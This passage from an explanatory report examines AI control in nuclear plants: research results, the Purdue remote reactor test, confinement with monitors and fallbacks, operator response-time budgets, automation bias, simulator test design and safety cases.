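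A practical advantage of putting AI above conventional controllers is that if the AI fails, the controllers can hold their last targets while the crew decides what to do. However, both studies used simulations, so neither shows how a crew would work with such a system. In an American plant, the rule requiring a licensed operator's consent would also apply.

### A language model that sets control rods

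Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, gave AI more direct authority, though only in a simulator. They trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to convert a requested power change into a rod command, which specifies a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of rods.

Training had two phases. The model first learned what valid commands look like, without any information about power, and then learned which commands produce which power changes. Without the first phase, the model almost never reached the target.

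They then ran 2,000 new cases in the simulator and counted how often the final power was close enough to the target.

| Training examples | Within 5 per cent | Within 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

More data made the model more reliable, and with 100,000 examples no run missed by more than 10 per cent. Two simple formulas that convert the requested change into a rod movement came within 5 per cent in 40.7 and 75.8 per cent of runs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these formulas are weak competitors and that modern conventional controllers would do better.

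Even the best model missed the 5 per cent band in 53 of the 2,000 runs. At that rate, a plant that changed power twice a day would have about 19 misses a year. All 53 misses came from requested changes of less than 10 per cent, where the model succeeded 86 per cent of the time. Small adjustments like these are the most routine part of an operator's job. For a change of less than 5 per cent, leaving the rods alone would also have kept power within the band.

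The test also left out most of what makes control difficult. The model issued one command per run and received no readings while the power changed, so it couldn't correct errors, which an ordinary controller does continuously. Every run began with the rods in the same positions, and a run counted as a success if the final power was right, regardless of what happened during the run. The researchers did not test faulty sensors or abnormal conditions. They present the model as a possible component of a system with other safeguards, not as a safety solution by itself, which seems right.

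### The Purdue test

In July 2026, three American institutions announced that they had adjusted the power of Purdue University's reactor, PUR-1, from Idaho Falls (Idaho National Laboratory, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*, 2026). The test used high-performance computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia.

PUR-1 produces about enough power to run ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). The reactor dates from 1962, and the university replaced its analogue controls with digital ones in 2019. It has three control rods and is cooled by the natural circulation of water, without pumps. A large power reactor produces roughly 300,000 times as much heat, and its operators must manage high pressure, xenon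 and decay heat, which matter little at PUR-1.

The task was to hold the power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. The researchers began with a conventional digital control loop, which measured the power and corrected deviations. They then made the loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model that ran in physics simulation software. Idaho National Laboratory doesn't compare the two methods in its announcement, so the announcement is not evidence that AI held the power steadier than the conventional loop.

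Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the demonstration, and the reactor's own safety systems could override the remote commands throughout. Operators of PUR-1 need an NRC licence, but the laboratory's account doesn't specify whether they approved each movement, watched, ready to shut the reactor down, or had other work to do. A plant that wanted to copy the arrangement would have to choose between these very different jobs.

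*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment at Purdue in more detail. The twin updates once a second. Over two cycles of raising and lowering the reactor's power, its predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2 per cent on average. A controller that relied on these predictions alone would perform badly, so it also needs feedback from the real reactor.

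Encrypting the reactor's signals and transmitting them remotely took an average of about 390 milliseconds of each second, which left 610 for the models to run. If data go missing, the system can estimate the reactor's state from its last known condition until the readings return. The estimate becomes less reliable as the gap grows, so the controller should stop moving the rod after a set time.

Further work of this kind is planned. Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the US Department of Energy is part of the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science. Idaho National Laboratory links the Purdue test to the same programme and describes its approach as "human-in-the-loop workflows". This description is a statement of intent and doesn't specify how much the human would decide.

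### Confining the software

The Purdue arrangement is a good example of confinement, which means limiting an AI component's inputs, outputs and authority so that its failures have bounded effects. Theos and colleagues connected the twin's commands to a separate auxiliary rod rather than to the reactor's control rods. The auxiliary rod, apparently the one in the July test, contains indium foil and has only a small effect on the chain reaction. Reactor data leave through a device that passes information only outward. The rod's most advanced controller also has limits on reactor power, on how fast the power may change, and on reactivity, a measure of how strongly a change pushes the chain reaction up or down.

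The small effect of the rod is the most dependable of these limits because no software error can change it. Its importance comes from delayed neutrons. In PUR-1, about 0.75 per cent of neutrons appear seconds or minutes after the fission that leads to them, and they slow down any rise in power. If *ρ* is the added reactivity and *T* is the time in which power grows by a factor of about 2.7, then for slow changes:

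ρ = sum of βᵢ / (1 + λᵢT)

Here βᵢ is the fraction of neutrons in each of six delayed groups, and λᵢ is the rate at which that group appears. If the auxiliary rod's full travel added a tenth of the 0.75 per cent, *T* would be about 80 seconds with the values that Theos and colleagues give for PUR-1. The power would then double in a little under a minute, leaving the protection system plenty of time to act. If software could add more than the full 0.75 per cent, the power could multiply within a second or so.

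Software limits are easier to install but depend on more components working. A limit on rod position, for example, is only as reliable as the sensor that measures the position. At Purdue, the auxiliary rod's position sensor was noisy and sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects, so the researchers had to filter its signal and move the sensor.

Adelard's measures for dealing with AI failures include a monitor architecture, in which a monitor restricts the AI and provides ways to recover when something goes wrong. Such a design generally has four layers. The example here is a hypothetical plant that uses AI to control the injection flow for pump A, although an ordinary controller could do this job. All the limits in the example are invented.

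1. Limits on commands. The AI may set injection only between 7 and 10 gallons a minute and may change it by no more than 0.2 gallons each minute.
2. An independent check. A separate meter measures the flow down into the reactor circuit, and a simple program compares it with a minimum of 2 gallons a minute.
3. A fallback controller. If the flow drops below the minimum, the program disconnects the AI, and conventional equipment sets the injection valve to a fixed position.
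4. A return to manual control. If the flow doesn't recover within two minutes, an alarm sounds and the operator takes over.

The command limits look sufficient at first. Even if leak-off rose to 6 gallons a minute, the lowest permitted injection would still push a gallon down into the reactor circuit:

7 − 6 = 1

But this only limits the flow the AI commands, which can differ from the actual flow. If the injection meter reads 1.5 gallons too high, a command for 7 gallons delivers 5.5, and hot water starts to rise towards the seal. The independent check would detect this because it uses a different meter. A fallback controller that relied on the injection meter would repeat the error, so the one in this example sets a valve position instead of a flow.

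Monitors can also intervene too often. Theos and colleagues illustrate their anomaly detector with a threshold that gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal checks, which would mean 180 false alarms an hour at one check a second. Theos and colleagues propose measuring the rate of alarms over a period. Adelard identifies a related problem with more autonomous systems. The first steps of a good but unusual plan can look like a failure, so an operator or a monitor may interrupt it halfway.

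Stopping the model from learning once it is in service also helps. Otherwise, as Adelard points out, the plant would have to show that every possible later change in the model's behaviour was safe.

Confinement weakens the case for using AI in some places. The fallback controller has to be good enough to keep the plant safe, and if it also does the routine job nearly as well as the AI, the AI adds complexity for little gain. The case for AI is stronger where the simple fallback is safe but inefficient and the AI can save fuel, reduce wear or coordinate many controllers.

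### A time budget for taking over

The last layer of the monitor architecture assumes that the operator is able to take over. Adelard warns that a person in the loop doesn't necessarily make a system safe, because that person has to recognise the need to intervene and then get the plant to a safe state in time. A plant can make a first check with simple arithmetic:

time left = time to the limit − (noticing + understanding + agreeing + acting)

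Suppose the worn seal suddenly gets worse one night. Leak-off starts at 3.6 gallons a minute and rises by 0.2 each minute, and the plant's limit for this pump is 6. The crew has 12 minutes:

(6.0 − 3.6) / 0.2 = 12

The crew takes 3 minutes to notice the rise, 4 to understand it, 2 to agree on a response and 1 to act.

| Situation | Noticing | Understanding | Agreeing | Acting | Total | Time left |
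|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator sees an early warning | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Operator is busy elsewhere | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 13 | −1 |
| Crew waits for the fixed alarm at 5 gallons | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 14 | −2 |

A three-minute delay in noticing is enough to exceed the limit. The fixed alarm worked well enough for slow wear, but it sounds too late here.

A margin of 2 minutes is also less comfortable than it looks, because these times are averages. Suppose they vary between crews with standard deviations of 1.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 minutes. If the variations are independent, the total has a standard deviation of:

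√(1.5² + 2² + 1² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.7 minutes

If the total follows a normal distribution, nearly a quarter of crews would take more than 12 minutes. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, the plant would need an average margin of about 6.4 minutes. The times are probably not independent, since a crew too busy to notice quickly will often be slow to understand as well, and that makes long delays more likely.

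The easiest way for a crew to save time is to agree in advance on what to do. If the shift manager decides at the start of the shift that the crew will shut down once a confirmed leak-off reading passes 4.5 gallons a minute, the crew will have little left to discuss when that happens. Better displays can help operators notice and understand a problem faster. If operators still wouldn't have enough time to respond, the plant needs a slower process, an earlier warning or an automatic response, and should not count on a person to take over.

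### Unclear modes and bad moments

Operators take longer to understand a situation when they don't know what the automation is doing. The injection controller in the example could be adjusting the flow, holding it at one end of its permitted range, or disconnected, with the fallback controller active. The flow reading might be the same in all three cases, but each requires a different response from the operator. A display should therefore show which controller is active, what it is set to maintain and how much of its range is left, and the software should always notify the operator when it changes modes.

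Switching between controllers can disturb the plant. At Chernobyl in April 1986, less than an hour before the explosion, the reactor's power fell unexpectedly from about 500 to 30 megawatts of heat while the crew was changing from one automatic power controller to another. Investigators could not establish whether the operator or the equipment was at fault. The crew then withdrew many control rods to raise the power, partly to overcome the build-up of xenon, which made the reactor much more dangerous. The reactor's design and the conduct of that night's test explain far more of the disaster, but the episode is a reason to test every transition between controllers as well as each controller alone. The incoming controller should start from the plant's present state so that the switch doesn't cause a jump.

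Automation also tends to hand control back to operators at the worst moment, because it disengages when conditions exceed its limits. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilots had to take over at night with unreliable speed readings, and they did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

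Automatic injection can make this worse because it masks the seal's wear until the AI runs out of range. If the AI keeps 5 gallons a minute flowing down and may inject at most 10, that happens when leak-off reaches 5:

10 − 5 = 5

At a rise of 0.2 gallons each minute, this takes 7 minutes. An operator who watches only the downward flow sees a normal reading during those 7 minutes. Even if the operator then notices the problem immediately, only 5 minutes remain for work that takes at least 7.

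The software should alert the crew well before it reaches the limit of its range. If it normally injects 8.6 gallons a minute, a warning at 9.3 would come halfway to its maximum, after 3.5 minutes, and leave 8.5 minutes before it reached that maximum. The crew would need 7 minutes to respond after noticing the warning, so it would have 1.5 minutes to notice it. The fallback should also keep the plant steady until a named operator confirms taking control, so that the crew never believes the software is in control after it has disconnected. For changes too fast for any crew, the protection system has to act first.

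## Testing whether operators remain in control

The response times in the pump seal's time budget were only illustrative. A plant that relies on its operators to correct an AI system has to define what it means by control, then measure the real times with its own crews in a simulator.

### What counts as control

A crew is in control of a disturbance if it does four things:

- It notices the fault.
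- It understands the fault well enough to choose the right response.
- It can overrule the machine, which takes authority, working controls and the confidence to use them.
- It does so before the plant reaches a limit.

Evaluators can test operator control in a simulator. They know which fault they introduced, so they can compare it with the crew's diagnosis. Video shows when an operator first mentions the fault, and the simulator's log records when the crew disconnects the AI or acts against its advice.

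A run should count as a success only if the crew does all four. Suppose crews manage each of them in 95 per cent of runs, and the failures are unrelated:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Crews would then lose control in almost one run in five, although every separate score looks good.

Having a person in the room does not guarantee that the person is in control. An operator who approves each recommendation without checking it satisfies a rule requiring human approval but exercises no control. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) gives a military example from John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews twice fired on friendly aircraft that their system had classified as threats, and three people died. The crews were trained and at their posts, but Hawley attributed the incidents to unwarranted trust in the classification and to training that had put too little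 emphasis on checking it.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator who hands a task to software no longer learns about the plant by doing that task and has less reason to look at the instruments, especially after months without an error. If the software then fails, the operator has to work out the state of the plant before responding. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the view that the problem should grow as the machine takes over more of the task. The lumberjack effect is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but make performance worse when it fails.

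Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For each study, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked them again by the result, and used Kendall's tau to calculate how well the two rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

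| Result | Studies | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Six of the studies compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Across these six, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. If that is right, operators lose little control when software flags an abnormal leak-off, but a lot when it also chooses the response.

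The −0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six studies appear to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from the same Berlin group. One was *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Rankings also omit the size of an effect, so a tau of −1 could reflect a delay of two seconds or two minutes. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 studies, and Wickens and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of real operators in complex settings as an obvious drawback.

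### Experiments with nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. They used data from an experiment that the Halden project ran in 2002 for other purposes. Eight crews of three worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing help from a computerised procedure system.

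Each crew began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the operators were supposed to close a second valve in the same line, the step that finally stopped the loss of water at Three Mile Island. The researchers then triggered a disturbance and later an automatic reactor shutdown, and the stuck valve mattered again in both.

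More automation did not measurably slow the crews, worsen their handling of the fault or change their workload. Their situation awareness score rose, although it had been predicted to fall. In line with the prediction, the operators reported poorer cooperation with the more automated versions and more difficulty staying in the loop.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections, and Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

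The fault in the experiment was in a valve rather than in the procedure software, which worked as designed. This limits the test, because software that helps with faults and keeps working might well improve fault handling. However, the software could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew did lose its help, and real automation often stops for this kind of reason. The experiment is therefore relevant to automation that stops, but it provides no evidence about an AI system that keeps running and gives wrong advice.

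**The awareness measure was unsuitable.** After each run, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. An operator who has to overrule a machine needs to know the valve's position. Pausing a realistic scenario to ask questions does disrupt the work, which is why Jamieson and Skraaning chose the questionnaire.

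Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection that there were too few crews by adding data from two more scenarios. This gave the analysis an estimated 94 per cent chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This is their best reply to the objection, but readers need to know the assumed effect size to judge it.

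Jamieson and Skraaning played down the operators' ratings, arguing that people may dislike software because it is new to them. But the questionnaires may have shown effects partly because they provided more data. The figures in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) imply about 22 individual answers per condition, while each condition had only eight crew response times.

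The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. An earlier experiment, at a simulator of the French utility EDF, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure. The statistics imply just six participants. One of Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describes them as mostly engineers, who worked alone and could ignore the software, while another lists them as licensed operators.

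In a third Halden experiment, in 2009, software did nearly everything needed to take the simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts searched performance data, video and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of what was happening. They judged that operators had probably lost track in 17 cases and were in the loop in 127. On closer study, they did not find the expected decline in performance. However, the crews had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, and people monitor unfamiliar automation more closely than automation they have trusted for years.

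Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. They tried to rank six scenarios from a 1998 experiment by the recorded activity of controllers, interlocks and other automatic devices. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula they used.

The laboratory evidence is a good reason to test for the out-of-the-loop problem, but it is too weak to predict how much the problem will affect a particular crew. The nuclear experiments show that the problem isn't inevitable, but not that operators avoid it when a familiar AI tool is wrong. A plant therefore still needs to test, even if it uses a chart to choose a "safe" degree of automation.

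### Decision aids and transparency

Experiments on decision aids for nuclear operators tend to test whether a good aid helps. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) built an aid that matched symptoms to abnormal operating procedures and tested it on graduate students acting as operators. With the aid, the students chose procedures faster, made fewer errors and reported less mental workload. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it is unclear whether the students understood the plant better or simply followed the aid.

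Designers often propose transparency as the remedy. Tests with licensed nuclear crews gave mixed results. Military research has produced more experiments, many of which use a model with three layers of information: the automation's goal, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome.

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the attempts to validate this model, and the results were uneven:

- Task performance sometimes improved, but not steadily as designers added layers.
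- Effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to some aspects of it.
- Effects on trust were convincing in some experiments and confined to parts of the data in others.
- Situation awareness improved slightly in one experiment and not at all in another.

The transparent displays differed so much, even within one laboratory, that the experiments did not all test the same idea. A vendor who offers such a display should have to show that crews using it catch more of the AI's mistakes.

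### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. An operator who accepts a message that the leak-off transmitter is faulty, even though a separate flow meter confirms the leak, commits an error of commission. Ignoring a rising trend because the AI has raised no warning is an error of omission.

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute in Washington, collected measurements of the effect for the PSAM 18 conference on nuclear risk assessment. The figures come from these original studies:

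- Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave written hospital cases to clinicians in 13 American states. Accurate AI raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 when the AI also explained its answers, a difference small enough to be chance.
- Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had resident doctors read electrocardiograms. Accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent when the computer's interpretation was wrong.
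- Friedman and colleagues (1999) and Westbrook and colleagues (2005) counted how often clinicians replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after consulting a computer. With a review by Goddard and colleagues (2012), these studies give a range of 6 to 11 per cent.
- Goh and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy on a chest-pain case from 47 to 65 per cent in one patient group and from 63 to 80 per cent in another.
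- Mosier and colleagues (1998) studied pilots who had said that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert. In the simulator, they did.

Stein describes the harm in the Jabbour study as more than three times the benefit. It was 3.9 times the smaller gain and 2.6 times the larger. If *q* is the share of cases in which the AI is misleading, the smaller gain and the loss balance when:

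2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q

This gives *q* ≈ 0.20, so an aid that misled clinicians in fewer than one case in five would still raise their average accuracy. That may be acceptable if all errors are about equally serious. At a nuclear plant, the harm from one wrongly accepted diagnosis could outweigh the benefit of many slightly better ones, so average accuracy is the wrong measure.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that teams were no better than individuals at catching problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable missed fewer of these problems and were less likely to follow incorrect automated advice.

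Distrust can also do damage, for instance when it develops after many false warnings. Researchers call trust miscalibrated when it doesn't match how reliable the machine is in a given situation. A test has to cover both too much trust and too little.

### How far these results carry over

Automation bias may be weaker in a control room than in the medical studies, where clinicians read written cases alone and had no second instrument to check. A reactor crew has redundant gauges, written procedures and colleagues whose job is to question a decision. The percentages from the medical studies are therefore not estimates for operators, but the studies do show that qualified people abandon correct judgements often enough to matter.

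Stein writes about regulators' reviews of safety documents, which can take months. This work is closer to that of a system engineer who screens early-warning messages than to that of a crew with 12 minutes. Stein expects slow work to give people time to think more carefully, but also to get used to accepting the software's output.

Students know less than operators, so they should catch fewer errors. But they also haven't spent years with a machine that is nearly always right, which could make them less likely to overlook its mistakes. According to the reviews Stein cites, expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

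AI tools fail much too often in laboratory experiments. Participants often encounter several failures in one session, whereas a crew might work with a tool for years before its first serious mistake. People detect later failures better than the first, so typical experiments probably make operators look more alert than they would be in a plant.

Simplified simulators are useful for comparing designs at low cost. *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*, by Hall, Boring and colleagues, for example, used a small simulator called Rancor. But people's times on such a simulator are a poor guide to times in a control room with hundreds of instruments. To address this problem in its own research, the NRC decided in 2018, after three baseline experiments, to check the method and findings with formerly licensed operators, using a full-scale analogue simulator and a smaller digital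 one.

Even a full-scope simulator may not match the plants where a system will be used. Hall, Joe and colleagues (2022) note in *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* that Halden's fully digital control room may be more advanced than those in American plants, most of which mix digital and analogue equipment. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, expect small and advanced reactors to bring more automation, but few crews with experience of such plants are available for testing.

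### A test plan

The plant should test its own licensed crews, and first let them work with the AI for several sessions in which the AI is nearly always right. Otherwise the test measures how people treat an unfamiliar tool. Each crew should then do some runs with the AI and some without it, in random order. The faults should be equally hard but different in each run, so that a crew can't reuse an earlier answer.

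The fast-failing pump seal, which gives the crew 12 minutes, could provide one set of runs.

| The AI is | What it displays | What a crew in control does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | After 2 minutes, a warning that the seal is failing | Confirms the leak on a separate flow meter and follows the procedure |
| Wrong | After 2 minutes, a message that the leak-off transmitter is faulty | Sees that the separate meter has changed too, and rejects the message |
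| Silent | Nothing | Notices the trend and acts on it |
| Late | After 7 minutes, a correct warning, just as the fixed alarm sounds | Is already responding |

A crew that waits for the late warning will run out of time. The plan also needs runs in which the pump is working properly but the AI falsely warns of a fault, because otherwise a crew that rejected all of the AI's advice would pass every run in which that advice was wrong.

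Runs with the same faults but only the ordinary displays and alarms show whether crews do worse with the AI than without it. If crews without the AI notice the leak after 3 minutes and crews with a silent AI take 6, the AI's silence has delayed them by 3 minutes, which is enough to exceed the limit in the earlier time budget.

Evaluators should fix the pass marks before the first run and record five things:

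- **Detection.** Did anyone in the crew notice the fault, and did they notice it before the AI or an alarm pointed it out?
- **Time.** The log should separate noticing, understanding, agreeing and acting, because each delay has a different remedy.
- **Situation awareness.** In some runs, evaluators pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask about the present state, such as whether leak-off from pump A is rising. The questions can give the crew hints, so evaluators should mix in irrelevant ones and leave other runs uninterrupted.
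- **Workload.** A short questionnaire after each run is the usual method. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of automation*, also measured the activity of railway signallers at three levels of automation. Activity is worth recording in a control room, because an operator who feels comfortable may have stopped checking.
- **Justified overrides.** Evaluators should count rejections of wrong advice separately from rejections of right advice.

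An override rate alone does not measure how well a crew tells right advice from wrong, which is the most important difference between crews. Suppose an AI gives 20 pieces of advice, of which 16 are right and 4 are wrong. One crew rejects the 4 wrong ones. Another accepts those 4 and rejects 4 of the right ones. Both crews have an override rate of 20 per cent, but the first made no mistakes and the second made 8.

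The plant's training simulator is the most realistic place for the test because it copies the control room exactly, but it is hard to modify and book. Hall, Joe and colleagues cite a 1992 survey in which such simulators ran for an average of 2,000 hours a year, about 38 hours a week. A research simulator is easier to change, so a plant could use one to compare early designs and keep its own simulator for the final test.

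### How many runs are enough

Suppose crews keep control in all 20 runs of a test. The result sounds excellent, but it is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

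| Runs without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if crews keep control in all of 20 test runs, their true rate of losing control could still be as high as about one in seven. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 independent runs without a failure, or 473 runs if one crew fails. At an hour each, 299 runs would occupy a simulator for about eight weeks of normal use.

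Independence is the harder condition. If five crews do four runs each, the 20 runs are not 20 separate pieces of evidence, because a careful crew is likely to be careful every time. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per crew and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.5:

20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8

The 20 runs then provide about as much evidence as 8 independent runs, and the failure rate could still be 31 per cent. Data on first surprises are even harder to collect, because each crew can have only one. If the 94 American reactors have about five crews each, observing 299 first surprises would use up nearly two-thirds of all US crews.

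Small tests can also miss real differences in response time. Suppose the difference between a crew's response times with and without the AI varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. A test with eight crews then has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real average delay only if the delay is about 2.3 minutes or more. The crew in the pump example had a margin of 2 minutes, so the test could easily show "no significant difference" even if the delay used up the whole margin.

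A test with 20 runs is still worth doing because it can find problems. If three crews out of five accept the message about the faulty transmitter, that is enough to show that the display needs work, even without statistical analysis. The evaluators should make the scenarios hard and study every near miss. After the vendor changes the display, the count of successful runs starts again from zero.

For rarer failures, a company could collect evidence over years by putting wrong or missing AI advice into regular simulator training without telling crews which session contains it. With 21 reactors and five crews at each, one such run per crew per year would give 315 runs in three years. The runs would not be fully independent, since each crew would appear three times, and they could be pooled only if the AI stayed much the same. If crews caught fewer of the inserted errors in the third year than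 in the first, the company would know that they had begun to trust the software too much, which a test before installation cannot show. Stein recommends a similar blind test for regulators' staff, along with records of how often they accept, change or dispute the AI's output.

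## Showing that the system is safe enough to use

Simulator trials measure how often a crew catches an AI tool's mistakes, but a plant's licensee also has to show what would happen if the crew missed one. In Britain, the licensee does this in a safety case, the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British offshore operators have had to submit safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, according to NCC Group (2026), Adelard's parent company. American nuclear licensees file different documents but have to answer much the same questions.

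### The parts of a safety case

The table outlines a case for a tool that advises the crew on the seals of four reactor coolant pumps.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | At 90 to 100 per cent power, the tool flags unusual leak-off and suggests causes to licensed operators. It cannot operate equipment. |
| Hazards | It blames the transmitter when a seal is failing, stays silent, warns too late, or warns so often that the crew ignores it. |
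| Claim placed on the AI | It finds slow wear before the fixed alarm does, often enough to be worth having. Nobody relies on it to protect the seal. |
| Evidence | Results on recorded faults from real pumps, and trials with the plant's own crews |
| Defences if it fails | The fixed alarm, the written pump procedure and the protection system, none of which uses the tool |

The defences need the closest checking. The fixed alarm leaves the crew plenty of time to respond to slow wear, but it left them 2 minutes short for the fast-failing seal in the earlier time budget. The licensee would have to add an earlier alarm or an automatic response for that hazard.

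Engineers usually look for hazards by going through a system connection by connection and asking what would happen if each signal were too high, too low, late or missing. Adelard recommends doing the same for information and people, for example by asking whether an operator might trust a display too much. Some hazards are indirect. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC, gives the example of AI software with no safety role that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often.

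Adelard sets out three claims that a licensee can make about an AI component:

- Its failures do no harm, whatever its output.
- Its failures could do harm, but other equipment or people prevent it.
- Its failures could do harm, but using it removes a greater risk.

The argument that failure would be harmless is the easiest of these to defend, but it isn't enough. As Adelard points out, even a random number generator would be safe if every possible output were harmless. British licensees must also reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, so they have to compare the AI with the alternatives. Arguing that AI removes more risk than it adds requires reasonable estimates of both, and good estimates of the risk from AI are scarce. Most control-room tools will therefore have to rely on other defences.

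### Why AI is hard to assure

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) breaks the argument into three further claims: that the licensee has defined the system's requirements well enough, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. AI makes all three harder to support.

Engineers can specify that an alarm must sound at 5 gallons a minute, but they can't list every combination of readings that means a worn seal. They supply examples instead, and in practice the training data become the specification. If those data contain few examples of worn seals at reduced power, the tool's requirements in that condition are vague, even if the written specification looks complete. Failures are also hard to define, because an unusual answer may still be correct.

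In Britain, two kinds of evidence support the claim that a computer system meets its requirements: good practice at every stage of development and an independent assessment of the finished product. Adelard finds both weaker for AI. Good practice is still changing, and following it doesn't remove faults stage by stage as it does in ordinary software. Independent assessors can examine the code that runs the model, but they can usually only test the trained model from outside.

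Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs covers very few of the possible cases. If a model reads 20 sensors and engineers divide each sensor's range into only 10 steps, there are 10²⁰ combinations of readings. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 3 million years. Engineers test ordinary controllers at a few points and assume they behave reasonably between those points. Adelard warns that a trained model's output can change abruptly between two tested points, which undermines that assumption.

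If a licensee relies on human supervision to fill the gap, it needs separate evidence, such as the crew trials, that operators will catch the AI's errors. Adelard observes that companies often include a person as a "liability sink", who is expected to deal with AI errors that are hard to spot or explain. Operators need a way to report that something seems wrong before they can prove it, and records that let them trace an answer back to its data.

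Because of these problems, nobody can build enough confidence in the model alone, so Adelard's main advice is that the licensee should assess the whole system, including the sensors, training data, displays, procedures, operators, vendor and any outside computing service. This advice is sound, but it adds work. A plant that buys a finished product can't assess anything the vendor won't disclose, which may include the training data.

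### Whether anyone can calculate a failure rate

Nuclear safety analysis multiplies failure rates, so engineers would like a failure rate for the AI. In 2024, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) stated that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They concluded that the system's design might have to provide the necessary reliability, because the component's own reliability could not be demonstrated.

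Taken literally, the statement is a little too strong, because engineers can count errors in a sample when the task is narrow. A common target in weld inspection is a 90 per cent chance of detecting a defect, shown with 95 per cent confidence. A system that finds 29 out of 29 test defects meets this target, by the same calculation used for the simulator runs.

By the same calculation, it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, and about 3 million to show the one in a million that Bye has in mind for process control. The tests must also resemble real operation, with each situation about as common as it will be at the plant. Nobody can draw a representative sample of disturbances that have never happened, and a wrong answer could matter most in those cases.

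Later work has not solved this. In 2026, Adelard judged that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, and warned against using a model's own "confidence" value in reliability calculations. ONR has become somewhat more hopeful about system design. Its sandbox report acknowledges that research has not found suitable ways to assure AI where failure would have significant consequences, but describes signs that suitable designs may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

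### Two exercises with regulators

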